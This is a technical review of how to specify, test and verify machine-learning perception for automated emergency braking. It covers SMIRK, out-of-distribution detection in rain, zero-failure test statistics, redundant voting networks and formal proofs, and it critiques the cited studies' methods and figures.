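*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the requirements and complete safety case for SMIRK, a simulated emergency-braking system. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

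The top-level requirement was to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. At a hazard workshop, the developers identified that SMIRK could violate this by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which they call ghost braking. They judged a missed pedestrian more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but has no chance to counteract sudden ghost braking.

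Borg and colleagues therefore split the requirement in two. The recognition component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios, and it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The phrase "resemble the training data" is as vague as "flag unfamiliar inputs", but they made it testable by allowing no more than one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres and by simulating five unfamiliar objects crossing the road: spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.

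The requirement for pedestrians limits misses to 7 per cent within 50 metres and adds a rule about consecutive frames. In 99 per cent of five-frame sequences, each lasting half a second, the network may miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame. This closes the gap in the stop-sign requirement, because a network that missed one pedestrian in 20 on every frame would break the rule.

Borg and colleagues also refined the requirements before testing. After a formal inspection of the requirements document, they added that the network must identify pedestrians whatever their size and appearance. A table links most of the requirements to the data needed to meet them, so developers can see which data to examine when SMIRK violates a requirement.

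A more automated car could copy SMIRK's separation of hazards but not its response to an alarm. SMIRK's ODD covers only clear daytime weather, which excludes rain. If the network found a pedestrian in the rain and the autoencoder flagged the image, SMIRK would not brake. That can be acceptable at Level 1, where the driver remains responsible. At Level 3 or 4, an OOD alarm should make the car more cautious and never remove a pedestrian from the planner's list.

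### REAL: from failures to obstacles

Developers who correct only the recorded scene may fix the dark coat and miss the next pedestrian, who carries a dark umbrella. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, address this with a framework called REAL. They write the aim of development as

D, S ⊨ R,

which means that under the conditions D, the system S satisfies the requirements R. A failure is a set of conditions in which it does not.

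The developers first ask whether the conditions are realistic and inside the ODD. If not, they call the failure "spurious", though it may show that the ODD needs a clearer limit. They then group similar valid failures under an "obstacle", a general condition that prevents the system from meeting its goal. To remove the obstacle, they can change the data, the model or the control software, which all belong to S, or revise R or D.

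Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a braking system in the CARLA simulator that used the network YOLOv5s. They varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, distance and clothing. The network consistently missed children, and did worse in fog or when the pedestrian did not stand out well. The researchers grouped the failures into three obstacles: small size, low visual prominence and poor visibility. They counted fog at a 50 per cent setting as a valid failure but treated extreme fog as a sign that the ODD needed a visibility limit. By the same reasoning, the obstacle at dusk is low contrast between a pedestrian and a wet road, which also covers the umbrella.

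They then compared several changes.

| Change | Result | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network, YOLOv5m | mAP rose from 0.47 to 0.55. | Running time rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds, and late braking at short distances persisted. |
| Training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather. Successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100%. | Developers had to obtain the examples and retrain the network. |
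| Training on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%. | The failures with children and in fog remained. |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%. | The car reacts to much weaker detections. |

Bennaceur and colleagues blame the late braking on the larger network's longer running time, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

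The samples were also small. The 8 per cent is two collisions in 25 runs, and the original fog experiment had five runs for each type of pedestrian. The added training examples were simulated, like the tests, so the same number might achieve less on real roads. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not isolate the effect of their framework, because retraining on suitable examples can work without it. REAL adds a documented reason for choosing those examples.

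### What each remedy costs

The remedies for a failure in rain differ in what they can correct.

| Remedy | What it can improve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the networks on rainy images | Wrong votes in rain | Collecting and labelling images, then repeating the tests of the networks, the vote and the detector |
| Retrain the detector on rainy images | False alarms in rain inside the ODD | Possible loss of alarms on rainy images that the networks get wrong |
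| Change the detector's threshold | Either false alarms or missed alarms | More errors of the other kind |
| Add a rain sensor | Alarms when rainfall exceeds the ODD limit | Hardware, calibration and a new part that can fail |
| Narrow the ODD | Exposure to the conditions in which the system fails | Fewer hours of automated driving and more fallbacks when the weather changes |

A new threshold is the quickest option to introduce, but in the invented rain example it also blocked about 41 good outputs for each additional wrong vote it stopped. A rain sensor directly measures the quantity named in the ODD, so it can help with the alarm outside the ODD. It would not have helped at dusk, when the rain was light and the problem was contrast, but it could reduce false alarms by day if the detector used a separate threshold whenever the sensor detected rain.

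Narrowing the ODD requires no new training, but the car still has to recognise when it is leaving the ODD. The practitioners interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues called this a challenge, because engineers have to specify what to detect and how accurately. If rain begins during a drive, the car must also carry out its fallback on a wet road.

The best response to the failure at dusk is to exclude rain after sunset from the ODD at once and retrain the networks before allowing it again. A rain sensor and a clock are enough to enforce this limit. To reduce needless stops by day, developers should add rainy images to the detector's training data and check that the detector still flags the rainy images that the networks get wrong.

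Retraining the networks can make the detector appear worse. In the invented requirements, the vote omits the pedestrian in 10 of 1,000 encounters, and the detector misses one of those 10 errors. Suppose retraining corrects six of the nine errors the detector used to catch. The vote is now wrong in four encounters, and the detector still misses one. Its miss rate has risen from 10 to 25 per cent, which breaks the missed-alarm limit, although the planner receives no more unsafe outputs than before. Developers can then justify raising the missed-alarm limit to 25 per cent, provided they tighten the limit on wrong votes to 4 in 1,000.

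## How can the refined requirement be verified?

The four rain requirements need different kinds of evidence. Nobody can list every image of rain that a car may encounter, so developers can only use samples to estimate how often the detector raises a false alarm or misses a wrong vote. The software that turns a lasting alarm into a braking command has far fewer possible inputs, and developers can prove that some of its properties hold for every input.

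| Requirement | Evidence | What the developers count |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm limit | Labelled images and long drives in rain of up to 6 mm per hour | Alarms on frames where the vote is right, and needless fallbacks |
| Alarm outside the operational design domain (ODD) | Repeated runs into rain of more than 7.7 mm per hour, with instruments that measure the rain | Runs in which the alarm took longer than 2 seconds |
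| Missed-alarm limit | Encounters in rain inside the ODD in which the vote omitted a pedestrian | Encounters with no alarm in time |
| Fallback | A proof about the switching software, and braking tests on wet roads | Delay, braking and stopping distance |

ISO 21448 also separates the verification of known scenarios (clause 10) from the validation of unknown ones (clause 11), according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026). The pedestrian in the dark coat at dusk is now a known scenario. Developers can replay it with other coats, umbrellas and light levels and check that the system either reports the pedestrian or raises an alarm. Passing those replays doesn't show how the system handles scenes nobody has thought of, so developers also need a random sample of rainy driving.

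### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the detector misses a share p of wrong votes. If the wrong votes are independent, the probability that it catches n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Developers want a clean record to be unlikely for any detector that breaks the limit, so they choose n to make this probability no greater than a small number α. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α gives

n ≥ ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(α) ÷ p,

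because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is almost exactly 3, so the number of trials is about three divided by the limit. Gottschalk and colleagues derive the same rule for fatal accidents per kilometre.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of wrong votes go unflagged, developers need a sample of 299 wrong votes, all of them flagged. They can't tell which votes are wrong until they have labelled the frames, so if the vote is wrong on 2 per cent of rainy frames, they have to label about 15,000 rainy frames. At five minutes per frame, that takes 1,250 hours.

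The missed-alarm limit of 10 per cent is easier to demonstrate because it requires only 29 wrong votes. But the limit applies to encounters, and if the vote omits the pedestrian in 10 of every 1,000 encounters, collecting 29 wrong votes requires about 2,900 encounters.

A detector may also pass with a few misses if the test is longer. The table gives the number of wrong votes needed for 95 per cent confidence.

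| Missed alarms in the test | Wrong votes needed, 10% limit | Wrong votes needed, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

Developers must choose a row of the table before they start testing. If they extend the test after each miss until the detector passes, the stated confidence no longer holds. The shortest test also rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses 5 per cent of wrong votes has half the permitted miss rate, but it would catch 29 consecutive wrong votes, as this test requires, only 23 per cent of the time.

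The same arithmetic applies to the limits on late alarms and needless fallbacks. Showing that the alarm comes within 2 seconds in at least 99 per cent of runs takes 299 runs without a late alarm. Showing that there is at most one needless fallback in 50 hours takes about 150 hours of rainy driving without one. The 2 per cent limit on false alarms needs a different calculation, since no useful detector will avoid them completely. If the detector raises 10 false alarms on 1,000 independent frames where the vote is right, developers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1.7 per cent.

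Labels are enough to determine whether such an alarm was false, because that depends only on the vote. It is harder to establish whether the car needed to brake, because braking changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that assessors then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention.

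Their main result supports logging false and missed alarms separately. They consider an assessor who is initially 90 per cent confident that a safety monitor meets its design target, and who draws the most sceptical conclusion that this belief and the test record allow. In one example, the monitor fails for the first time after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log shows whether this was a false or a missed alarm, the assessor needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence. If the log shows only that the monitor failed, about a thousandth as many seems to be enough.

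The difference arises because a sceptic can suppose that a good monitor would almost never fail in that particular way, which would make the failure strong evidence of a bad monitor. If the log is vague, the assessor will miss this possibility and be too optimistic. The numbers are far larger than any rain test will reach, but the logging takes little effort.

### When frames are not independent

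Successive video frames are not independent trials because, as in the earlier rain example, one missed pedestrian can produce 80 wrong votes in a row. The 299 wrong votes could therefore come from only four pedestrians. If the detector caught all four, solving (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05 gives p = 0.53. The developers would then have shown only that it misses fewer than 53 per cent of wrong votes, rather than fewer than 1 per cent.

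Gottschalk and colleagues deal with this by counting one frame for every 1 to 10 metres of driving. At one frame every 10 metres, 15,000 frames require 150 kilometres of driving. They call the spacing an ad hoc assumption. It is probably too short for rain, because a drop on the lens or a shower can affect the images for several kilometres.

Statisticians can correct for such groups by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. If 300 wrong votes come from 30 rain showers, ten from each, and r is 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 55 independent votes. It is simpler and safer to count each pedestrian once and to spread the test over many days, roads and showers.

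Salako and Muhammad found that even slight doubt about whether trials are independent can undermine confidence based on failure-free testing. They let the probability of a failure depend on the previous outcome. As failure-free trials accumulated, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rose and then fell towards zero. A long run without failures may be due to easy conditions rather than a good monitor, so another thousand frames from the same drizzle add much less evidence than a hundred from a different kind of rain.

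### Testing after a repair

Developers can't verify the repair with the frames that guided it, because the networks may have learned those particular pedestrians and the developers chose the new threshold because it worked on those frames. They should still replay the frames after every change, since a failure would show that the repair doesn't work, but passes don't count toward the 299.

Developers should separate training and test data by drive, and preferably by place and date as well. If they split the frames of one video at random, almost every test frame will have a near-copy in the training set.

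Reusing a test set also makes a pass weaker evidence that a detector meets the requirement. Suppose 20 versions of a detector each miss exactly 1 per cent of wrong votes, so none meets a requirement to miss fewer than 1 per cent. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by catching all 299 wrong votes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64 per cent. Versions tested on the same frames would tend to pass or fail together, which lowers this figure. Developers who keep the best of many versions still need new frames for the final test.

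The repaired system also needs new tests in dry weather, because retraining can change every weight in a network. Worse performance in dry weather can cancel the gain in rain. In an invented example, 5 per cent of frames are rainy, as in the earlier calculation.

| | Wrong votes in rain | Wrong votes in dry weather | Wrong votes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 2.8% | 0.008% | 0.148% |
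| After retraining | 2.0% | 0.05% | 0.148% |

The large improvement in rain looks like a success, but the loss in dry weather is too small to notice in an ordinary test. To show that the dry error rate is below 0.01 per cent, developers would need about 30,000 independent dry frames with no wrong vote. They also have to check the detector, because one that has learned to accept rain may stop flagging a dirty lens on a dry day.

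Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant software updates or changes of environment, so the old software's failure-free record does not carry over to the repaired version. Other researchers have developed ways to reuse some of that record, but only if there is good reason to believe the change was an improvement.

### How much testing could redundancy save?

The invented rain requirements are mild enough to test directly, but a claim that the car kills fewer people than human drivers do is too demanding to test this way. Gottschalk and colleagues used German accident figures for 2019 to calculate how many labelled frames testing that claim would require. The table gives their best case.

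| Step | Assumption | Labelled frames |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km, with one frame every 10 m | 25 billion |
| 95% confidence with no fatal accident | Multiply by 3 | 75 billion |
| Ten times safer than a human driver | Multiply by 10 | 750 billion |
| Perception may cause half of the remaining risk | Multiply by 2 | 1.5 trillion |

Labelling the frames at five minutes each and the German minimum wage would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's gross domestic product that year. The worst-case estimate requires about 15,000 times as many frames.

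Redundancy could greatly reduce the testing needed. The best case allows one fatal perception failure in 5 billion kilometres. If the system fails only when two independent networks fail together, each network need only achieve the square root of that rate, about one failure in 71,000 kilometres. Showing that both networks achieve this takes about 520,000 kilometres, or 52 million frames.

| Evidence in the best case | Labelled frames | Labelling cost |
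|---|---|---|
| Direct test of the system | 1.5 trillion | €1.16 trillion |
| Two networks, correlation 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |
| Two independent networks | 52 million | €40 million |
| Three independent networks | 1.5 million | €1.2 million |

A correlation of 0.01 between two networks' misses raises the number of test frames needed about 700-fold. The camera's and the lidar's misses on real roads have a correlation of 0.40. At that correlation, testing two networks on separate frames would require almost as many frames as a direct test.

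In these figures, a failure means that all the networks are wrong at once. By the same method, three independent networks with a two-out-of-three vote would need about 150 million frames.

The developers would also have to show that the correlation is low, and Gottschalk and colleagues found that this takes about as much data as the direct test. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of frames, and redundancy brings its full benefit only if the correlation is no larger than the square root of the permitted failure rate p. Developers therefore need roughly z² ÷ p frames, where z² is about 2.7 in the best case, compared with 3 ÷ p for the direct test. They still have to wait for the rare occasions on which both networks fail, because only those show whether the networks fail together more often than chance.

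The same difficulty affects the vote and the detector. Perception as a whole is allowed to give the planner an unsafe output in 1 of 1,000 encounters, and testing this directly requires 2,995 encounters with no unsafe output. Testing the detector separately requires 29 wrong votes, which take about 2,900 encounters to collect, so splitting the requirement saves almost no testing. It helps only if developers can find wrong votes faster than ordinary driving produces them, for example by searching fleet recordings for radar returns from lanes that the networks reported as empty. But the wrong votes found this way may not be typical.

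### Generating test images from a requirement

Another way to find failures faster is to create images that match the requirement. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) does this for requirements of the form "If [precondition], then the learned component shall [postcondition]". In one of its examples, the component shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane.

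Their method first uses software to label the training images with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "within 10 meters". The researchers then select the images that satisfy the precondition and use them to adapt Flux, a general-purpose image generator. The adapted generator produces new images from the text of the precondition, so nobody has to define terms like "in the same lane" in pixels. Finally, a program checks the network's output on these images against the postcondition.

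The researchers tested 19 requirements on handwritten digits, photographs of faces and simulated driving. According to classifiers trained to recognise the glossary terms, 91.9 per cent of the generated images satisfied the requirements' preconditions, although the average for the driving requirements was 82.3 per cent. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements, and the reported false-positive rates were all below 11.5 per cent.

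Mozumder and colleagues calculate the false-positive rate as a share of all tests, not of the failures, so the rate can be low even when most of the failures are false. One requirement was that the network accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. The false-positive rate was 11.3 per cent, but when the researchers inspected 30 of the failures, every image contained a vehicle within 10 metres. The generator had produced the wrong scene, and the network had been right not to accelerate.

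The researchers suspected that the generator had not learned the distance precisely. They removed images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from its training set and generated 1,000 new tests. Only one failed, and its image also broke the precondition, so the false-positive rate fell to 0.1 per cent. They describe this as a refinement of the requirement driven by test failures, although they changed the selection of training images for the generator. The result also means that the tests revealed no confirmed failure for this requirement, so 16 of 19 is a fairer count than 17.

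Another requirement came closer to a real refinement. The network had to slow down whenever a red or yellow light controlled its lane, but it often did not. In the failing images, the light was far away. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that developers could add "within 25 meters" to the precondition. This finding is useful, but developers should make such a change only if a car has no reason to slow down earlier, because otherwise they would be changing the requirement to fit the network.

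For the failure at dusk, the precondition could be light rain, low light and a pedestrian in dark clothes in the lane. The postcondition would be that the vote includes the pedestrian or the detector raises an alarm. None of the published tests involves rain or an out-of-distribution detector. The detector may raise an alarm because of small artefacts left by the generator, and the test would then count that alarm as a success. Developers should therefore also generate ordinary dry scenes. If the detector flags those as well, its alarms on generated rain are not evidence that it recognises dangerous rain.

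Generated images also can't supply the 299 wrong votes for the zero-failure rule, because the rule requires a sample that reflects how often different scenes occur on the road, and generated images contain them in different proportions. A failure on a realistic generated image is a reason to correct the system, but the absence of failures is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

### How well can artificial rain stand in for real rain?

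Developers can test in a simulation, on a proving ground or on public roads. Simulated rain is cheap and repeatable, but *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov et al., 2026) reports that most methods draw streaks in the air and leave out puddles and reflections, although earlier research found that surface effects degrade segmentation more than streaks alone.

Their own method, CascadeRS, adds rain to a dry photograph in four stages. It mirrors and blurs the scene to create reflections on the road, then adds puddles with irregular random outlines, fog that thickens with distance, and ten layers of rain streaks. One existing network estimates how far away each part of the scene is, and another identifies the ground, so puddles don't appear on walls.

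In a survey of 77 people, real rain still received the highest ratings for realism. About 61 per cent of the ratings for CascadeRS were 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 60 per cent for TPSeNCE, a learned method whose faulty images the researchers had removed beforehand. These ratings measure how convincing the images look to people, but the differences from real rain that people notice may not be the ones that affect a network. CascadeRS also doesn't simulate drops on the lens.

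Testing the rainfall limits also requires rain of a known intensity. Wang and colleagues' simulated rain can be set to any intensity from 0 to 13 millimetres per hour, which covers the 6 and 7.7 in the requirements. Developers could use it to find the intensity at which the detector starts to raise alarms, then test around that point with real water.

On a proving ground, the camera, the windscreen and the drops are real, but the rainfall may differ from its setting. According to Xia and colleagues, a setting of 10 millimetres per hour at CARISSMA produced about 8.7. Even a small difference matters near the limit of the ODD. If the same ratio held at a setting of 8, the true rainfall would be about 7 millimetres per hour. The car would still be inside its ODD, and a detector that correctly stayed silent would appear to fail.

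Xia and colleagues propose measuring the rain along the test path instead of relying on the setting. They measured rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared the sizes and speeds of the drops with about 10,000 samples of natural rain. They also checked whether a lidar responded as it does in natural rain. The rain along one of the two best paths was equivalent to 8.28 ± 0.34 millimetres per hour, which would be just above the limit of 7.7.

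That precision would be good enough for the requirement, but the rain area is too short. A car at 50 km/h crosses its 7.2 metres in about half a second, while the detector has 2 seconds to raise an alarm, during which the car travels 28 metres. The lidar check also doesn't show that a camera would respond as it would in natural rain. Most of the earlier experiments that Xia and colleagues list used rain of at least 10 millimetres per hour, but the pedestrian at dusk disappeared in light rain.

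Artificial rain is therefore most useful for finding failures and comparing versions of the software. Before developers use it to estimate an error rate, they should test the same networks and detector in real rain of similar intensity. If the vote misses 4 per cent of pedestrians in artificial rain and 9 per cent in real rain, the artificial test is too easy, even if the rain looks realistic. The final test of the missed-alarm limit should use real rain.

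### What developers can prove

A car's camera can produce more different images than anyone could test, but a voter's inputs are much simpler. If each network reports a matched object as a car, a pedestrian, a cyclist, a motorcycle or nothing, three networks give 125 combinations. With the alarm on or off and a counter that runs from 0 to 10, the decision logic has 2,750 cases for one object. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, can go through all of them in every possible order.

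Model checking can reveal errors in a requirement as well as in the software. Suppose the counter returns to zero whenever a frame raises no alarm. If the alarm repeatedly comes on for nine frames and goes off for one, the fallback never starts. The software meets the requirement, because no alarm has lasted for 10 frames. But if developers use the model checker to test whether the car can keep driving normally with alarms on 90 per cent of frames, it will return this sequence as a counterexample. They could then change the requirement so that eight alarms in any 10 frames start the fallback.

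*Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, applies model checking to a related design. One channel, the commander, plans the car's path. A second channel, the monitor, determines where the road is free, and a checker passes the path to the actuators only if it lies entirely within that free space. The monitor measures objects less precisely than the commander, so the checker may reject a safe path. To prevent this, the monitor sends its free space to the commander, which plans a path inside the overlap of that space and its own.

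A proof by k-induction shows that, if the commander works correctly, the checker will reject its path only if the monitor is faulty. K-induction has two steps. The first shows that a property holds in the first k states of every possible run. The second shows that whenever the property has held for k states in a row, it also holds in the next. Together, the steps prove the property for runs of any length. An expert needed less than a month to build the model and the proof, and a laptop checked the properties in seconds.

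An early proof attempt failed because the researchers had expected the output to be either the ideal path or no path at all. The model checker found a third case, in which a faulty commander produces a different path that the monitor accepts because it is still good enough.

Part of the proof holds only if the commander and the monitor don't both fail, but heavy rain might cause both to fail. The model also treats sensor data as an abstract input and doesn't cover missed obstacles. Similarly, developers of a three-network system can prove that it always accepts an object when two votes match, but they can't prove that two networks will detect a pedestrian.

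### Checking the safety argument itself

A safety argument can fail even if every piece of evidence in it is correct. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, show this with a pedestrian detector whose boxes are sometimes too small. They first question intersection over union (IoU) as a measure of safety. A box that leaves out part of the pedestrian can have a higher IoU than a large box that contains the whole person, but a planner that avoids only the box is safer with the large one.

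Their remedy is to enlarge every box. In their example, making each box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high is enough to cover every label in the training data. The first version of the argument was

- the training data faithfully represent the ODD;
- in the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labels;
- therefore, in the ODD, the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrians.

The researchers translated this argument into logic and tried to derive its conclusion with PVS, a theorem prover. The derivation failed, although the argument looks convincing, because two premises were missing: that the labels contain the pedestrians, and that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. Once they added both, the conclusion followed.

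The test depends on correct labels, but an annotator may overlook the same dark coat that all three networks miss. The test would then record the vote as right and leave the encounter out of the sample of wrong votes. If the detector also raised no alarm, the test would miss a failure it was meant to count. To verify the missed-alarm limit, developers should therefore have people check rainy frames against another source, such as lidar or a second camera with a clean lens.

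The example also shows a problem with confidence scores. Some safety engineers assign a confidence to each piece of evidence and combine the values into a score for the conclusion. If they had 100 per cent confidence in both original claims, they might also assign 100 per cent to the conclusion, even though it does not follow from them. Cheng, Schuster and Burton conclude that such a score is only an upper bound on confidence in the conclusion.

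Their proof shows that the conclusion follows from the claims, not that the claims are true. They deliberately use a very strong version of the first claim, in which anything that holds for every training image also holds for every image in the ODD. No set of rain images could justify this version. In practice, developers have to replace it with an estimated error rate, and the conclusion then becomes probabilistic.

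### Combining proofs with estimates

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) combine estimated error rates with a proof about the rest of the system. They studied TaxiNet, a network developed by Boeing that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. They sorted the test images into bright and dark and counted how often the network gave each possible answer for each true position. They used these counts to set the probabilities in a model that also included the steering software and the aircraft's movement.

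The network estimated the heading correctly on 91.25 per cent of bright images and 53.87 per cent of dark ones. The next table shows the effect on the whole system, measured as the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps, if it has at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead.

| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Worst-case probability of an error |
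|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times the true figure for bright conditions and little more than half the true figure for dark ones. Developers who pool wet and dry frames would make the same mistake, so rain needs its own data and model. Light and heavy rain may need separate models too.

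Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for conditions that change in an unknown order. If the probability of an error in any one segment is at most ε, whatever the condition, then over k segments it is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 0.001 for each minute of driving, the limit for an hour of changing weather is 5.8 per cent. The rule applies only if ε is valid for the situation at the start of every segment, and the researchers use a solver to check this.

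The calculation treats the measured error rates as exact, although they come from a limited number of images. Developers could use the upper end of each confidence interval instead. More seriously, the model draws a new perception error at every step, based only on the aircraft's current state, while a real network's errors tend to persist. As with the stop signs, an error rate per frame doesn't distinguish brief misses from never detecting a few pedestrians at all, so a model of a car in rain needs error rates for whole encounters.

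## What have tests of whole systems shown, and what are the alternatives?

Separate error rates for the networks, the voter and the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector don't show how they affect one another. In simulation, a car crashed because it responded badly to the lack of a majority, even though the voter had applied its rule correctly, and a detector that removed phantom objects also removed real pedestrians. Tests on a real car have been more limited.

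### A car poster and a person on the ground

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany that closely resembles the three-network design. Several different AI models run at the same time, and each lists the objects it detects. A "function monitor" compares the lists, but only within a zone around the car whose size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. A majority of the models must confirm each object in this zone. If one model deviates too far from the others, the voter excludes it, and the software merges the remaining lists.

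An "anomaly monitor" acts as the OOD detector, examining the sensor data with autoencoders and similar networks. When it raises an alarm, the car should switch to conventional software that groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. A remote operator can also stop the car or take control.

Limiting the comparison to the zone avoids needless stops over a distant object or a car in the next lane. Excluding a whole model is riskier, because if two models miss a cyclist and the third detects one, the voter removes the only correct list. The decision table for the three-network car would instead keep the cyclist as a tentative object.

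The researchers fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with a roof box of sensors and drove it in a car park. In one trial, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model labelled the picture a truck, while the lidar model received only a few points and did not label them. When the box entered the zone, the function monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

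In the other trial, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the perception model on this recording, it recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

These trials show that the monitors can run on a real car and trigger its brakes, but they do not answer the central questions. Only two models ran, so a majority vote could not settle their disagreement. A second camera model might well have made the same mistake as the first, giving a two-to-one vote for a truck that wasn't there. Aslam and colleagues evaluated each monitor separately and without error rates, and they did not test the switch to the lidar software.

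The retraining result is also weaker than it looks, because a repair should be tested on scenes that were not used to guide it. In the second run, the car made no emergency stop, although the person still lay in its path. The paper shows that the model recognised the person but does not report whether the car braked normally.

An earlier version of the function monitor ran on a model car in a laboratory. Its safety requirement is that at least two sensor sources must consistently detect the objects near the car (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024, *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*). Comparing two lists of detected objects cannot fully verify this, because the lists still agree if both networks miss a pedestrian.

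### Simulated driving with damaged networks

Wen, Mendonça and colleagues counted collisions in the driving simulator CARLA for *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024). A simulated car followed another vehicle along one route, using up to three sizes of the object detector YOLOv5, all with the same camera images. The researchers damaged some of the networks by changing weights in a randomly chosen layer to values between −100 and 300. They ran each combination of networks ten times. The table adds up the runs for combinations of the same kind.

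| Networks in the system | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 of 30 |
| One damaged | 27 of 30 |
| Two healthy | 0 of 10 |
| One healthy, one damaged | 13 of 20 |
| Two damaged | 9 of 10 |
| Three healthy | 0 of 10 |
| Two healthy, one damaged | 0 of 20 |
| One healthy, two damaged | 12 of 20 |
| Three damaged | 8 of 10 |

Two healthy networks outvoted a damaged one every time, which is the purpose of triple redundancy. But a single healthy network had no collisions either, so the experiment can't show that voting reduces the errors networks learn in training. It also can't show that collisions are rare, because it included only 20 runs on one route. Even if the runs were independent, 20 without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 per cent.

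This kind of damage is relatively easy for the voter to handle. A damaged network scatters wrong boxes over the image, and the voter accepted two boxes only if they had the same label and an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.8. Wrong boxes from two damaged networks will seldom meet that condition by chance. Rain is a harder test because it can make several networks miss the same pedestrian.

The crashes with one healthy and one damaged network have a different cause. When the two networks disagreed, the voter gave no output and the car kept its previous speed and acceleration. The car started the run moving and close behind another vehicle, so it often hit that vehicle within the first few seconds. The voter was correct to give no output, but the car had no fallback. Slowing down at the first disagreement might have prevented some of the 13 crashes.

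### Does it help to renew the networks?

If damage builds up, a car can reload each network from a safe copy. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight CARLA routes, five times each. Each run lasted about 30 seconds, and a healthy network was damaged after 8 seconds on average. Every 3 seconds, the system picked one of the three networks and reloaded it, which took about half a second. It favoured damaged networks, choosing them with a probability of two-thirds.

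The car crashed in 33 of 40 runs without this timed renewal and in none of 40 with it. The researchers also varied the renewal interval on one route. There were no crashes in five runs at 3 seconds, one at 5 seconds, two at 7 and three at 9. The samples are tiny, but the trend is as expected, since a longer interval gives a second network more time to fail before the first recovers.

Renewal restores the weights that the developers installed. This can remove the effects of a memory fault or a cyberattack, but it also restores every weakness from training, so a network that misses dark coats in light rain will miss them just as often after a reload. Frequent renewal also reduces redundancy. With the 3-second interval, one of the three networks is unavailable for about a sixth of the time, and the vote then needs both of the others to agree.

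Wen and colleagues also calculated how often systems of traffic-sign classifiers would avoid a wrong output over a long period, assuming damage about every 25 minutes and renewal every 5 minutes.

| Classifiers | Without timed renewal | With timed renewal |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Two classifiers do better than three because the calculation treats a disagreement between two as a safe pause, not as an error. Such pauses would be common, because with the error rates and overlap in the paper, one healthy classifier would be right and the other wrong on about 7 per cent of images. In the 2024 simulation, the same kind of pause led to crashes. Two classifiers are therefore safer than three only if the car can do something safe when the two disagree.

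The figures for three classifiers also appear to contain an error. The calculation rates a system higher when all three are damaged (92.7 per cent) than when only one is (88.2 per cent), which makes no sense. The formula for three classifiers in the same condition seems to multiply by the error rate once too often. Correcting it lowers the 92.7 per cent to about 80 per cent, which would make three classifiers look worse overall, so the ranking would not change.

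### What SMIRK's detector removed

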